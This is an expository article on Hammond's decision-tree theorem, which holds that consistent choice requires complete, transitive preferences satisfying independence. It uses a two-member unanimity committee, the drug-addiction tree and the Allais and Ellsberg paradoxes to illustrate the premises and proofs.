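# Decision-tree arguments that consistent choice requires complete, ordered preferences, and how committee agents answer them

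## Preferences, committees and decision trees

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given its aims and beliefs. The standard account assumes that the agent can rank any two options, ties included, and that the ranking has no loops. A good choice is then one that no available option outranks. Whether a reasonable agent must have such a ranking is an old dispute. One line of argument for this requirement is that an agent with gaps or loops in its preferences may do badly over a sequence of decisions, even if each decision looks fine by itself.

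In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned this argument into a theorem. He started from a few premises about how an agent behaves across all finite decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events. These premises imply that the agent chooses as if it ranked all outcomes completely, and as if its ranking of gambles met a further condition, independence. The result is awkward for agents made up of several parties. Two business partners may each know exactly what they want but agree on only some comparisons. If they act together only where they agree, the partnership has no complete ranking.

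### Preference and choice

An agent *weakly prefers* one option to another when it regards the first as at least as good as the second. For example, a guest weakly prefers tea to coffee if they would happily take tea when both are on offer. The preference is *strict* if the agent does not also weakly prefer the second option to the first, as when the guest would take the tea but refuse the coffee. An agent that weakly prefers each option to the other is *indifferent* between them, like a shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup.

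Preferences are *complete* when, for every pair of options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. A diner who can compare any two dishes on the menu, allowing for ties, has complete preferences over the menu. Preferences are *transitive* when an agent who weakly prefers x to y, and y to z, also weakly prefers x to z. For example, a diner with transitive preferences who ranks soup above salad and salad above bread also ranks soup above bread. Completeness does not guarantee transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of Jay, who prefers a very stimulating, badly paid job to a fairly stimulating one with decent pay, and prefers that one to a dull job with high pay. But Jay prefers the dull job to the very stimulating one because the salary gap between them is so large. Jay can compare every pair but cannot list the jobs from best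 to worst. Preferences that are complete and transitive form an *ordering*.

Independence concerns lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. Somebody who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Oslo and staying at home. More generally, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, should never change which of them the agent prefers. In symbols, for lotteries λ, μ and ν and any α strictly between 0 and 1:

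$$\lambda \succsim \mu \iff \alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\nu \succsim \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu$$

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* gives the usual defence of the axiom, which is that the agent gets the same thing either way if the coin lands tails and is back at the original choice if it lands heads. Many people violate the axiom, even though this defence sounds plausible. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised, most subjects take a certain $1 million over a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in 89% of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

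An agent whose ordering satisfies independence and a technical condition called continuity maximises expected utility. This means we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

An agent's *choice set* contains the available options that it finds acceptable. A guest offered tea, coffee and dishwater might have the choice set {tea, coffee}. The set can contain several options, but it is never empty, because an agent facing a decision always takes one of the available options. Doing nothing counts as an option when it is possible.

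Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defines preference in terms of choice sets. If only y is acceptable from the pair {y, z}, the agent strictly prefers y. If both are acceptable, the agent is indifferent. This definition makes preferences complete, because at least one member of every pair has to be acceptable. It also classes agents who cannot compare two options as indifferent, along with agents who find them equally good, because both will accept either option.

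### Telling a gap from a tie

When an agent prefers neither of two options, the options may be equally good, or they may form a *preference gap*, in which neither is preferred even though they are not equally good. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. If two job offers are equally good, adding $100 to one makes the agent prefer it. If the agent still has no preference after the improvement, the original offers form a preference gap.

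The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and if the legal career is improved slightly, it still does not seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument, but a version for preferences is older. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

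Not everyone accepts that such cases reveal real gaps. Perhaps one career is better and the person does not know which. Or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald", and it is indeterminate which career is better; John Broome has argued for something like this view. Chang holds that the careers stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". These are serious objections about the value of careers. They have much less force when an agent's gaps come from disagreement among its members, because such gaps can arise even when every member's preferences are definite and known.

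### A committee of two

Suppose a committee agent has two members, each with its own utility function. It can choose among three options, A = (6,2), A-minus = (5,1) and B = (2,6), where each pair gives the option's value to the first and second member. The committee follows the *unanimity rule*, so it prefers one option to another only if every member does. It finds an option acceptable if there is no available option that the committee prefers.

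| Pair | First member | Second member | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A-minus | prefers A (6 to 5) | prefers A (2 to 1) | prefers A |
| A and B | prefers A (6 to 2) | prefers B (6 to 2) | no preference |
| A-minus and B | prefers A-minus (5 to 2) | prefers B (6 to 1) | no preference |

With all three options available, the choice set is {A, B}. With only A-minus and B available, both are acceptable.

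The small-improvement test shows that the committee has gaps here rather than ties. The committee has no preference between A-minus and B. Improving A-minus to A benefits both members, so the committee prefers A to A-minus, but it still has no preference between A and B. If these were ties on a single scale of value, B would have the same score as both A and A-minus. A and A-minus would then have the same score, and the committee would not prefer A.

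Although the committee's preferences have gaps, its strict preferences contain no loops, because neither member's do. They also satisfy independence, provided that each member judges lotteries by expected utility. For example, the committee prefers A to A-minus, and it also prefers a fair coin toss between A and B to one between A-minus and B, because the first lottery is worth 4 to each member and the second is worth 3.5.

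A single person can show the same pattern. In Broome's version of the story of Abraham, refusing at the outset to take Isaac to the mountain (A) is better than turning back at its foot (A-minus), because by then the trust between father and son has suffered. Broome assumes that the values of saving Isaac and obeying God cannot be weighed against each other, so neither way of saving Isaac is better or worse than obeying God (B).

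### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree represents a problem that unfolds in steps. A square marks a choice node, where the agent picks a branch. A circle marks a chance node, where chance determines the branch and each branch has a stated probability greater than zero. Every path ends in a consequence. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) includes in the consequence everything relevant that happens along the path, not only the final state of affairs. A *subtree* is the part of a tree from a given node onward, treated as a tree of its own.

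A *strategy* specifies one branch at every choice node in the tree, including nodes that the agent may never reach. Together with the probabilities at the chance nodes, it determines a single consequence or lottery over consequences. The tree's *feasible set* contains every consequence or lottery that results from one of the available strategies.

Suppose the committee faces a tree that begins with a fair coin toss. Tails gives it A, and heads lets it choose between A-minus and B. The committee therefore has two strategies. "Take A-minus if heads" produces an even lottery between A and A-minus, worth 5.5 to the first member and 1.5 to the second. "Take B if heads" produces an even lottery between A and B, worth 4 to each. These two lotteries make up the feasible set, and the members disagree about which is better, so both are acceptable as plans.

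The subject began with the worry that an agent might not carry out a plan it found acceptable at the start, and nothing so far rules this out.

### From changing tastes to Hammond's theorem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who divides a fixed stock of goods over a number of years, choosing the plan that looks best today. Strotz concluded that a consumer who is free to reconsider will generally not follow the plan, even when nothing unexpected happens.

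The trouble comes from discounting by distance in time. Suppose that in 1956 a consumer gives the current year's enjoyment a weight of 1, the next year's 1/2 and the year after's 2/5. In 1956, enjoyment in 1957 counts 1.25 times as much as enjoyment in 1958. When 1957 arrives, the same weights make it count twice as much, and the consumer spends more than planned. Weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 would avoid this, since each year would always count twice as much as the next. Strotz proved that, for utilities of this general form, only discounting at a constant rate keeps the consumer to the original plan whenever it is reviewed.

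According to Strotz, a consumer who foresees the problem can precommit by removing future options or attaching a penalty to them. Alternatively, the consumer can use consistent planning, which means discarding every plan that their later self would abandon and choosing the best of the rest.

Strotz also came close to the idea of a committee. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to a family of brothers in which the oldest always divides the income from an estate and the oldest dies each year. But the brothers hold power in turn, whereas the members of a committee decide together at every node. The committee's tastes never change, so changing tastes cannot explain any difficulty it has with a sequence of choices.

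In 1976 Hammond extended Strotz's problem from consumption plans to decision trees. In his best-known example, which Lotito works through, somebody is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. At the first square the person can abstain or start. Anyone who starts reaches a second square, where they can stop while the drug is still harmless or go on to addiction. At the outset the person likes "start, then stop" best, abstaining next and addiction least, but anyone who starts will prefer to go on by the second square. A naive chooser plans to stop in time and ends up addicted. A sophisticated chooser predicts this, sees that "start, then stop" is not attainable, and abstains. Hammond showed that, under special assumptions, neither kind of chooser's behaviour corresponds to a preference relation unless tastes are consistent in the relevant sense. His abstract is on the University of Warwick's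 *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page.

Economists usually treat a long series of decisions as one choice of a lifelong policy, an approach Hammond called "metastatic" after a book by William Vickrey. Hammond's 1977 paper asked when such once-for-all choices can always be spread over a sequence of decisions, whatever its structure, without the agent departing from them. For an individual, this is possible if and only if the choices correspond to an ordering, so the result about carrying out plans became an argument for complete and transitive preferences.

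In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019), Hammond said he had been dissatisfied with the money pump, the standard argument for transitivity. In that argument, a trader exploits an agent whose preferences form a loop by charging a fee for each exchange around it. The argument typically ignores the likelihood that the agent will pay less for each exchange as its wealth runs down. Hammond's 1977 result needed no trader or fees, but it covered only choices without risk. In 1980, he realised that the same idea applied to trees with chance nodes and would also yield independence. His 1988 theorem combined the two results.

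Hammond states that the theorem excludes preferences under which some consequences are incomparable. Hammond had already considered the committee's case in the earlier paper on ethics, where the first question raised about theories of social choice is why society should have an ordering at all, when it could use the incomplete preferences behind the Pareto rule (economists' name for ranking by unanimity). If the theorem holds for every consistent agent, the two members above cannot consistently leave B unranked against both A and A-minus. Given continuity, consistency would also require them to choose as a single utility maximiser would, with one number for each option.

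## Hammond's premises, stated exactly

Hammond's theorem starts from behaviour and derives preferences from it. Let Y be the set of consequences that can matter to the agent, T a finite decision tree whose paths end in members of Y, and n a choice node in T. A *behaviour rule* β assigns to each such tree and node the set β(T, n) of moves the agent finds acceptable there. For example, if two business partners would accept either of two suppliers, the set contains both moves.

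Like a choice set, this set is never empty. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) contains a plain-language summary of the 1988 paper. An AI model wrote the summary, and Hammond approved it. In the summary, the ban on empty sets is part of the framework rather than a premise, although the proofs rely on it.

### Unrestricted domain

The first premise is that the behaviour rule covers every choice node of every logically possible finite tree with consequences in Y. If we write 𝒯(Y) for the collection of all such trees, the premise is:

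$$\beta(T,n)\neq\emptyset \quad\text{for every } T\in\mathcal{T}(Y) \text{ and every choice node } n \text{ of } T$$

"Every" is meant literally. An agent who cares about Rome, Oslo and home needs an answer for a single choice between Rome and Oslo, for a tree with forty squares, and for a tree in which a coin toss determines whether Rome is still on offer. Most of these problems will never arise, but Hammond argued in 1992 that a complete theory should handle them anyway, since a theory for only some trees would give no answer to problems that might conceivably come up. The premise also makes it possible to construct whatever tree a proof requires.

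### Subtree consistency

Let T(n) be the subtree that begins at node n. Because the domain is unrestricted, the behaviour rule also applies to this subtree as a separate problem. Subtree consistency requires the two applications to agree:

$$\beta(T(n),n')=\beta(T,n') \quad\text{for every node } n \text{ of } T \text{ and every choice node } n' \text{ of } T(n)$$

The committee's coin toss gives it A on tails and a choice between A-minus and B on heads. If it would accept either A-minus or B in a tree containing only that choice, it must also accept either one after heads, even though tails would have given it A.

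This premise concerns moves, not plans. Hammond points out in *Rationality in Economics* that the naive drug-taker, who plans to stop in time and then goes on to addiction, satisfies the premise despite seeming clearly inconsistent. Someone who has become addicted will go on at the second square, whether we treat that square as part of the original tree or as the start of a new one. The behaviour is therefore the same in both trees, even though it conflicts with the plan. Hammond considers the premise almost a tautology, a view that its critics reject.

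### Building the feasible set backwards

The remaining premise compares trees by their feasible sets. Listing every strategy is one way to find a feasible set, but working back from the ends of the paths is quicker.

Suppose a traveller can stay at home (H) or enter a free airline draw. With probability 0.4 the draw leads to a good offer, a choice between Rome (R) and Oslo (O). With probability 0.6 it leads to a poor offer, a choice between Oslo and staying at home.

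At a choice node, the feasible set is the union of the sets that lie beyond it, because the traveller can move towards any of them. The good offer therefore has the feasible set {R, O} and the poor offer has {O, H}. At a chance node, the traveller cannot pick the branch but can decide what to do on each one. We take one member from each branch's set, mix them using the branch probabilities, and repeat this for every combination. For the draw, this gives four lotteries:

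- 0.4R + 0.6O, from taking Rome if possible and otherwise Oslo
- 0.4R + 0.6H, from taking Rome if possible and otherwise staying at home
- O, from taking Oslo whatever the offer
- 0.4O + 0.6H, from taking Oslo after a good offer and staying at home after a poor one

At the first square, the traveller can also stay at home, so the whole tree's feasible set has five members. There are eight strategies, but the four that begin with staying at home have the same result, because they differ only in what the traveller would do at squares that those strategies never reach.

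The general rule has one line for each kind of node. Here γ(n) is the consequence at the end of a path, n′ ranges over the nodes immediately after n, and π(n′|n) is the probability of moving from n to n′:

$$F(T(n))=\begin{cases}\{\gamma(n)\} & \text{at the end of a path}\\[4pt] \bigcup_{n'}F(T(n')) & \text{at a choice node}\\[4pt] \sum_{n'}\pi(n'|n)\,F(T(n')) & \text{at a chance node}\end{cases}$$

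We find the tree's choice set, Φ<sub>β</sub>(T), in the same way, except that the union at a choice node includes only what follows the acceptable moves. Suppose the traveller would accept only Rome after a good offer, would accept either option after a poor one, and would not accept staying at home without entering the draw.

| Node | Feasible set | Acceptable moves | Choice set |
|---|---|---|---|
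| Good offer | R, O | Rome | R |
| Poor offer | O, H | Oslo or home | O, H |
| Draw | 0.4R + 0.6O, 0.4R + 0.6H, O, 0.4O + 0.6H | chance decides | 0.4R + 0.6O, 0.4R + 0.6H |
| First square | the same four, and H | enter the draw | 0.4R + 0.6O, 0.4R + 0.6H |

### Hammond's consequentialism

Two trees with the same feasible set must have the same choice set, according to the premise that Hammond calls consequentialism:

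$$F(T)=F(T') \;\Longrightarrow\; \Phi_\beta(T)=\Phi_\beta(T')$$

Suppose a travel agent offers the traveller the five lotteries above as tickets, all at once. This tree has a single square but the same feasible set as before, so the traveller must accept the tickets for 0.4R + 0.6O and 0.4R + 0.6H and refuse the other three. In general, there must be a single choice function C, defined on feasible sets, such that Φ<sub>β</sub>(T) = C(F(T)) in every tree.

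This premise is stronger than the slogan "only consequences matter". Someone could accept the slogan and still think that the order of decisions affects what it is sensible to do. Hammond's premise rules this out unless the order changes which consequences are available. Hammond compares it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's assumption that it makes no difference whether a player chooses each move as a game unfolds or gives an umpire a complete set of instructions at the start.

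The drug example shows that an agent can satisfy subtree consistency and still violate this premise. If an infallible commitment device lets the person choose among all three outcomes at a single decision node, they choose "start, then stop". In the original tree, where the second decision comes later, the naive chooser ends up addicted and the sophisticated chooser abstains. The feasible set is the same in both trees, so both choosers violate Hammond's consequentialism.

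Hammond's feasible set includes the result of every strategy that the tree permits, even one that the agent is certain to abandon. "Start, then stop" is therefore feasible in the original tree, although the sophisticated chooser could object that nobody with these tastes would carry it out. Much of the dispute over the theorem is about whether this is the right way to count an agent's options.

### Reduction comes with the definition

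Hammond's method for building feasible sets includes reduction, though he does not list it as a premise. At each chance node, the method multiplies the probabilities through, leaving only the final chance of each consequence. If an agent gets a prize only when two fair coins both land heads, the feasible set records a 1/4 chance of the prize, the same as for one spin of a wheel where one of four equal sectors wins.

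The same step treats plans as lotteries. For the traveller, "take Oslo whatever the offer" becomes O, just as booking Oslo directly would. The feasible set therefore does not reflect a preference for booking directly over waiting for the draw, unless the wait is part of the consequence. An agent who rejects reduction without changing the consequences must also reject Hammond's consequentialism.

The 1988 framework also has nodes where the agent learns an uncertain fact with no stated probabilities, such as which horse has won a race. A member of the feasible set is then a lottery over lists, each giving one consequence for every horse that might win. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond uses a version of the von Neumann and Morgenstern assumption to argue that it doesn't matter whether a roulette wheel spins before or after the race.

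### Why every chance branch needs a positive probability

Hammond removes any branch that has probability zero. Otherwise, he says, the premises would lead to the absurd conclusion that the agent is indifferent between everything.

Suppose a chance node leads home (H) with probability 1, and with probability 0 to a decision node offering Rome or Oslo. The feasible set is {H}, whatever the traveller would choose at the decision node. If only consequences may count against a move, neither Rome nor Oslo can be ruled out, so both are acceptable. Subtree consistency then makes both acceptable when the decision node stands alone. The same argument applies to any two options.

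Hammond reaches this result through the independence axiom, which the premises imply for chance nodes with positive probabilities. If the axiom also had to hold when α = 0, it would become:

$$\nu\succsim\nu \iff \lambda\succsim\mu$$

The left side is always true, so the right side would have to hold for every λ and μ.

The argument depends on both the formula for Hammond's consequentialism and the idea behind it, that moves with the same consequences must be equally acceptable. This idea rules out insisting on Rome at the unreachable square in the tree above. The formula alone does not, because the choice set is {H} even if the traveller would insist on Rome there.

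Pruning is one of three remedies Hammond describes. The second is to require subtree consistency only in subtrees the agent has a positive probability of reaching. The third is to replace zero probabilities with infinitesimal ones, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number. Hammond finds pruning eminently sensible for a single decision-maker. It is less suitable for games, where a player may stick to a strategy because of what would happen after a deviation that has probability zero.

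### McClennen's four conditions

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen split the same territory into four conditions, which Lotito sets out in words.

*Simple reduction* applies to trees in which the agent makes one choice at the start and chance determines everything after that. The agent must judge each plan in such a tree only by the lottery it produces.

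*Normal-form and extensive-form coincidence* extends this to trees with later choices by requiring the agent to accept the same plans in both forms of the tree. The extensive form is the original tree. The normal form replaces it with one choice among complete plans, and some mechanism then carries out the chosen plan.

Under *dynamic consistency*, what an agent finds acceptable on reaching a node must match what the plans it accepted at the start prescribe from that node onward.

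*Separability* requires the agent to accept the same continuations at a node as it would if the subtree starting there were a new problem with no history.

Hammond's consequentialism contains simple reduction and coincidence, which together make up what McClennen calls *plan reduction*. McClennen argues for this in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), citing Hammond's remark that the structure of a tree must be irrelevant to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. A tree and its normal form have the same feasible set, so an agent who satisfies Hammond's premise cannot treat them differently. McClennen's separability corresponds to Hammond's subtree consistency, although McClennen states his condition for plans and Hammond states his for moves.

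Neither premise by itself contains McClennen's dynamic consistency. Hammond's behaviour rule records only moves, so there is no earlier plan for a later move to contradict. Hammond's 2022 paper introduces plans, but allows the agent to revise them at every node. The agent carries out only the first move of its current plan, and these first moves make up its actual behaviour, which is therefore "dynamically consistent by construction", however often the plans change.

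That is consistency in a thin sense, but the premises also imply a more substantive kind. Hammond and Zank (2013), in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, derive dynamic consistency, separability and reduction from a single consequentialist hypothesis, provided that it applies to subtrees as well as to whole trees. The theorem concludes that the agent has a preference ordering that satisfies independence. Such an agent's best plan cannot lead with positive probability to a node where it would prefer to do something else, because switching to the preferred continuation would have made the whole plan better from the start.

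McClennen's conditions also distinguish agents that Hammond's premises group together. The naive drug-taker violates dynamic consistency by abandoning the plan. The sophisticated one plans to abstain and does, but violates coincidence, because they would have chosen "start, then stop" in the normal form. A *resolute* chooser follows the initial plan even if they would choose differently when considering the subtree afresh, so they start, then stop, and violate separability. In Hammond's terms, the naive and sophisticated choosers both violate consequentialism, while the resolute chooser violates subtree consistency.

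### Other meanings of "consequentialism"

Many authors use Hammond's word "consequentialism" for a different premise. Lotito explains that in the economist Mark Machina's work, it means treating the rest of the tree as a new tree, so that risks the agent has already run no longer count. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson likewise define it as the principle that a choice depends only on what could occur later. Both definitions correspond to subtree consistency. Hammond often calls subtree consistency "dynamic consistency", a term most others reserve for carrying out plans.

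| Requirement | Hammond | McClennen | Bradley and Stefánsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at each node as if the subtree stood alone | consistency, or dynamic consistency | separability | consequentialism |
| Carry out the plan adopted at the start | no separate premise | dynamic consistency | dynamic consistency |
| Treat a plan as equivalent to the lottery it produces | part of consequentialism | plan reduction | reduction |

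Because of this difference, an agent who violates consequentialism in one sense can satisfy it in another. Bradley and Stefánsson note that anyone who thinks resolute choice is rational must reject consequentialism. In Hammond's sense, however, the resolute drug-taker is the one who satisfies it, by reaching the same outcome in both trees.

Moral philosophers use "consequentialism" in another sense, for the doctrine that an act's rightness depends on how good its consequences are. Hammond's premise does not rank consequences, so an agent could satisfy it while always choosing what everyone else considers the worst one available.

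### Prerationality

In 2022 Hammond combined the three premises in a single definition. According to Grilo, Hammond regards this as an advance on the 1988 paper. The definition begins with a *regret function* R, which picks out the subset R(F) of a feasible set F that the agent would regret choosing. The choice set C(F) contains the other members of F, and the definition requires that there be at least one.

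By regret, Hammond means regret over mistakes that the agent could have recognised beforehand. He borrows an example from Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car, so he can predict that he would regret ordering it. Losing a sensible bet does not count, because it is bad luck and not a mistake. The unpleasant feeling of regret does not count either, since Hammond would include it among the consequences if it mattered.

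The definition applies to an agent's comparisons of pairs. Leaving uncertain facts aside, these comparisons are *prerational* if there are a choice function C that agrees with them on every pair, and a behaviour rule β, such that the following holds at every node n of every finite tree T:

$$\Phi_\beta(T(n)) = C(F(T(n))) = F(T(n))\setminus R(F(T(n)))$$

In other words, it must be possible to explain the agent's behaviour everywhere as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. The equation contains all three premises. It covers every finite tree, makes the choice set depend only on the feasible set, and applies the same behaviour rule to each subtree as to the whole. The agent need not think about regret when deciding, as long as its behaviour rule fits the equation.

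The committee of two would regret only one of its three options, A-minus, and only when A is available. This gives it a choice function that it can follow in any tree with only one choice node. To be prerational, it also needs a behaviour rule that satisfies the equation when one choice leads to another.

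## How the premises force an ordering and independence

A choice function that works at a single decision node may fail when one node leads to another. To find which choice functions fail, Hammond takes a set of options that an agent could choose from all at once and moves some of them behind a second decision node. The feasible set stays the same, so Hammond's consequentialism determines what the agent may end up with. The second node begins a subtree, where subtree consistency determines what the agent does. The two results must agree. Because the domain is unrestricted, the behaviour rule covers every tree used in the proof.

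Below, λ, μ and ν are lotteries, any of which may give one consequence for certain. A branch "leads to λ" if it leads to a chance node that produces consequences with λ's probabilities. As before, λ ≿ μ means that λ is acceptable when only λ and μ are available.

### A pair behind a second square

Let F be a finite feasible set, λ a member of it that the agent finds acceptable, and μ any other member. The tree T has two squares. At the first, the agent can either take any member of F except λ and μ, or move on to the second, where it chooses between λ and μ.

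1. Every member of F lies at the end of some path, so the tree's feasible set is F. By Hammond's consequentialism, its choice set is C(F).
2. C(F) contains λ, and the agent can get λ only by moving on. Moving on must therefore be acceptable.
3. The subtree at the second square has the feasible set {λ, μ}. By subtree consistency, the agent accepts the same moves there as it would if the subtree stood alone, so the acceptable results are C({λ, μ}).
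4. Since moving on is acceptable, everything in C({λ, μ}) is also in the choice set of the whole tree. In the other direction, if λ or μ is in that choice set, it got there through the second square and so belongs to C({λ, μ}).

The last step gives an equation between the small choice and the large one:

$$C(\{\lambda,\mu\}) = C(F)\cap\{\lambda,\mu\}$$

The same steps work when the second square leads to a larger set. If G is any subset of F that contains at least one member of C(F), then C(G) = C(F) ∩ G.

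### From pairs to an ordering

Hammond derives two facts from this tree. If λ is in C(F), then λ ≿ μ for every μ in F, because the left side of the equation must contain λ. If λ is in C(F) and μ ≿ λ, then μ is also in C(F), because the left side contains μ.

These facts show that C(F) consists of exactly those members of F that the agent weakly prefers to every member of F. By the first fact, everything in C(F) has this property. To see that nothing else does, suppose μ has it. C(F) is never empty, so it contains some λ. Then μ ≿ λ, so μ is in C(F) by the second fact. The agent's choices from pairs therefore determine its choices from every larger set.

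The definition of ≿ already makes it complete. For transitivity, suppose that λ ≿ μ and μ ≿ ν, and let F = {λ, μ, ν}. At least one of the three is in C(F):

- If it is λ, there is nothing to show.
- If it is μ, then λ ≿ μ puts λ in C(F) as well.
- If it is ν, then μ ≿ ν puts μ in C(F), and λ follows as before.

So λ is in C(F) in every case, and the first fact gives λ ≿ ν. The relation is an ordering.

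Jay, whose preferences among three jobs form a loop, shows what goes wrong without transitivity. Suppose Jay would take the very stimulating job if all three were on offer. The first square of a decision tree offers the fairly stimulating job or a move to a second square, which offers the other two. At the second square Jay takes the dull job for its much higher salary, just as Jay would if only those two jobs were ever on offer. Jay therefore never ends up with the very stimulating job, even though it is still feasible, and this violates Hammond's consequentialism. Choosing a different job from the three would not help, since for each job there is another that Jay prefers. Nor would finding all three acceptable, because Jay finds only one job acceptable in each pair.

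This half of the argument does not involve risk, so even an agent that cares only about sure outcomes and never reaches a chance node needs an ordering.

### A pair behind a chance node

The argument for independence puts the choice between two lotteries after a chance node instead of after another choice node. Let λ, μ and ν be lotteries and α a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The initial chance node leads with probability α to a choice between λ and μ, and with probability 1 − α to ν.

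The agent has two strategies, so the tree's feasible set is

$$F(T)=\{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\nu,\;\;\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu\}$$

By subtree consistency, the agent accepts λ at the square if and only if it accepts λ from {λ, μ} alone. The same goes for μ. Working backwards through the chance node, the choice set of the whole tree is whatever the agent accepts at the square, mixed with ν. By Hammond's consequentialism, this must equal the agent's choice from the two mixtures when they are on offer directly:

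$$C\big(\{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\nu,\;\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu\}\big)=\alpha\,C(\{\lambda,\mu\})+(1-\alpha)\nu$$

The first mixture is therefore acceptable from its pair exactly when λ is acceptable from {λ, μ}. That is the independence axiom:

$$\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\nu\succsim\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu \iff \lambda\succsim\mu$$

The last step requires α to be positive. Different lotteries then give different mixtures, so we can infer the choice at the square from the choice between mixtures.

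### The common-ratio tree

Suppose someone can choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, otherwise nothing. In a second problem, both chances are a quarter as large, so the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people take the sure $3,000 in the first problem and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. This is the common-ratio version of Allais's problem.

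No expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers those two options. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, preferring the sure $3,000 means

$$u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)$$

Dividing both sides by four gives

$$0.25\,u(3000)>0.2\,u(4000)$$

which is a preference for the 25% chance of $3,000.

The tree for the proof begins with a draw. With probability 3/4 the person gets nothing, and with probability 1/4 they reach a square, where they choose between $3,000 for sure and the 80% chance of $4,000. Taking the sure amount at the square gives a 25% chance of $3,000 overall, and taking the gamble gives a 1/4 × 4/5, or 20%, chance of $4,000. The tree therefore has the same feasible set as a direct choice between two tickets with those chances.

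| Chooser | Square on its own | Square after the draw | Two tickets | Premise violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, cautious | $3,000 | $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | none |
| Expected utility, bold | 80% gamble | 80% gamble | 20% chance of $4,000 | none |
| Allais-type, takes the sure amount after the draw | $3,000 | $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | Hammond's consequentialism |
| Allais-type, takes the gamble after the draw | $3,000 | 80% gamble | 20% chance of $4,000 | subtree consistency |

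What an Allais-type chooser does after winning the draw determines which premise they violate. Naive and sophisticated choosers both take the $3,000. They behaved differently in the drug example, but here the sophisticated chooser has no earlier square at which to avoid the problem. The resolute chooser takes the gamble because it was part of the plan they would have chosen at the start.

A person can also deny that the tree and the tickets have the same consequences. Getting nothing after turning down $3,000 may be worse than getting nothing from a ticket. If the description of the consequences should include that difference, the two problems have different feasible sets and the proof no longer applies to them. But then the person has to say why the difference matters and treat it the same way in other trees.

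Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, initially had Allais-type preferences in Allais's own problem. Hammond recounts that Savage used the story of the car radio to explain how such preferences could be a mistake. Savage changed his preferences and kept the axiom. The theorem does not require that response, since it shows only that the preferences are inconsistent with the premises.

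### Events without given probabilities

The same construction works when the agent learns an uncertain fact that has no stated probability. Here we need a separate preference relation for each event. Write ≿<sub>E</sub> for the agent's preferences once it knows that E has happened, and ⟨λ, ν⟩ for an option that gives λ if E₁ happens and ν if E₂ happens, where E₁ and E₂ exclude each other. The result is a form of Savage's *sure-thing principle*:

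$$\langle\lambda,\nu\rangle\succsim_{E_1\cup E_2}\langle\mu,\nu\rangle \iff \lambda\succsim_{E_1}\mu$$

To prove it, we replace the chance node in the last tree with a node where the agent learns which of the two events has happened. After E₁ the agent chooses between λ and μ, and after E₂ it gets ν. Subtree consistency fixes the choice after E₁, and Hammond's consequentialism requires the corresponding choice when the agent chooses directly between the two complete options. For example, a traveller prefers "Rome if Red wins the race, otherwise home" to "Oslo if Red wins, otherwise home" if and only if they prefer Rome to Oslo on learning that Red has won.

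This rules out a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered a prize for a correct bet on the color of one ball, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each comparison, both bets give the same result if the ball is yellow. By the sure-thing principle, both preferences should therefore match the person's preference between red and black on learning that the ball is not yellow, but the first favors red and the second favors black. Hammond concludes that the premises exclude theories in which an agent uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

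Hammond's principle is also stricter than Savage's, which allows for *null* events. When an event is null, an agent may prefer λ to μ given the event but be indifferent between two options that differ only in whether they give λ or μ if it happens. An agent might treat an event as null because it seems to have no chance of happening. Under Hammond's principle, a strict preference given the event always produces a strict preference between the complete options, so no event in a tree can be null. If the agent has subjective probabilities for these events, they must all be positive.

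### Any ordering that satisfies independence will do

The theorem also holds in the other direction. Start with any ordering that satisfies independence, and let C(F) be the set of best members of F. At each square, let the agent accept every move that keeps at least one of the best feasible results within reach:

$$\beta(T,n)=\{\,n' : F(T(n'))\cap C(F(T(n)))\neq\emptyset\,\}$$

Here n′ ranges over the nodes immediately after n. This rule covers every finite tree, because a finite set always has a best member under an ordering. It also satisfies subtree consistency, because the acceptable moves at n depend only on what lies ahead of n. Finally, we can prove by working back from the ends of the paths that the agent's acceptable results are always the best feasible ones, Φ<sub>β</sub>(T(n)) = C(F(T(n))), which gives Hammond's consequentialism.

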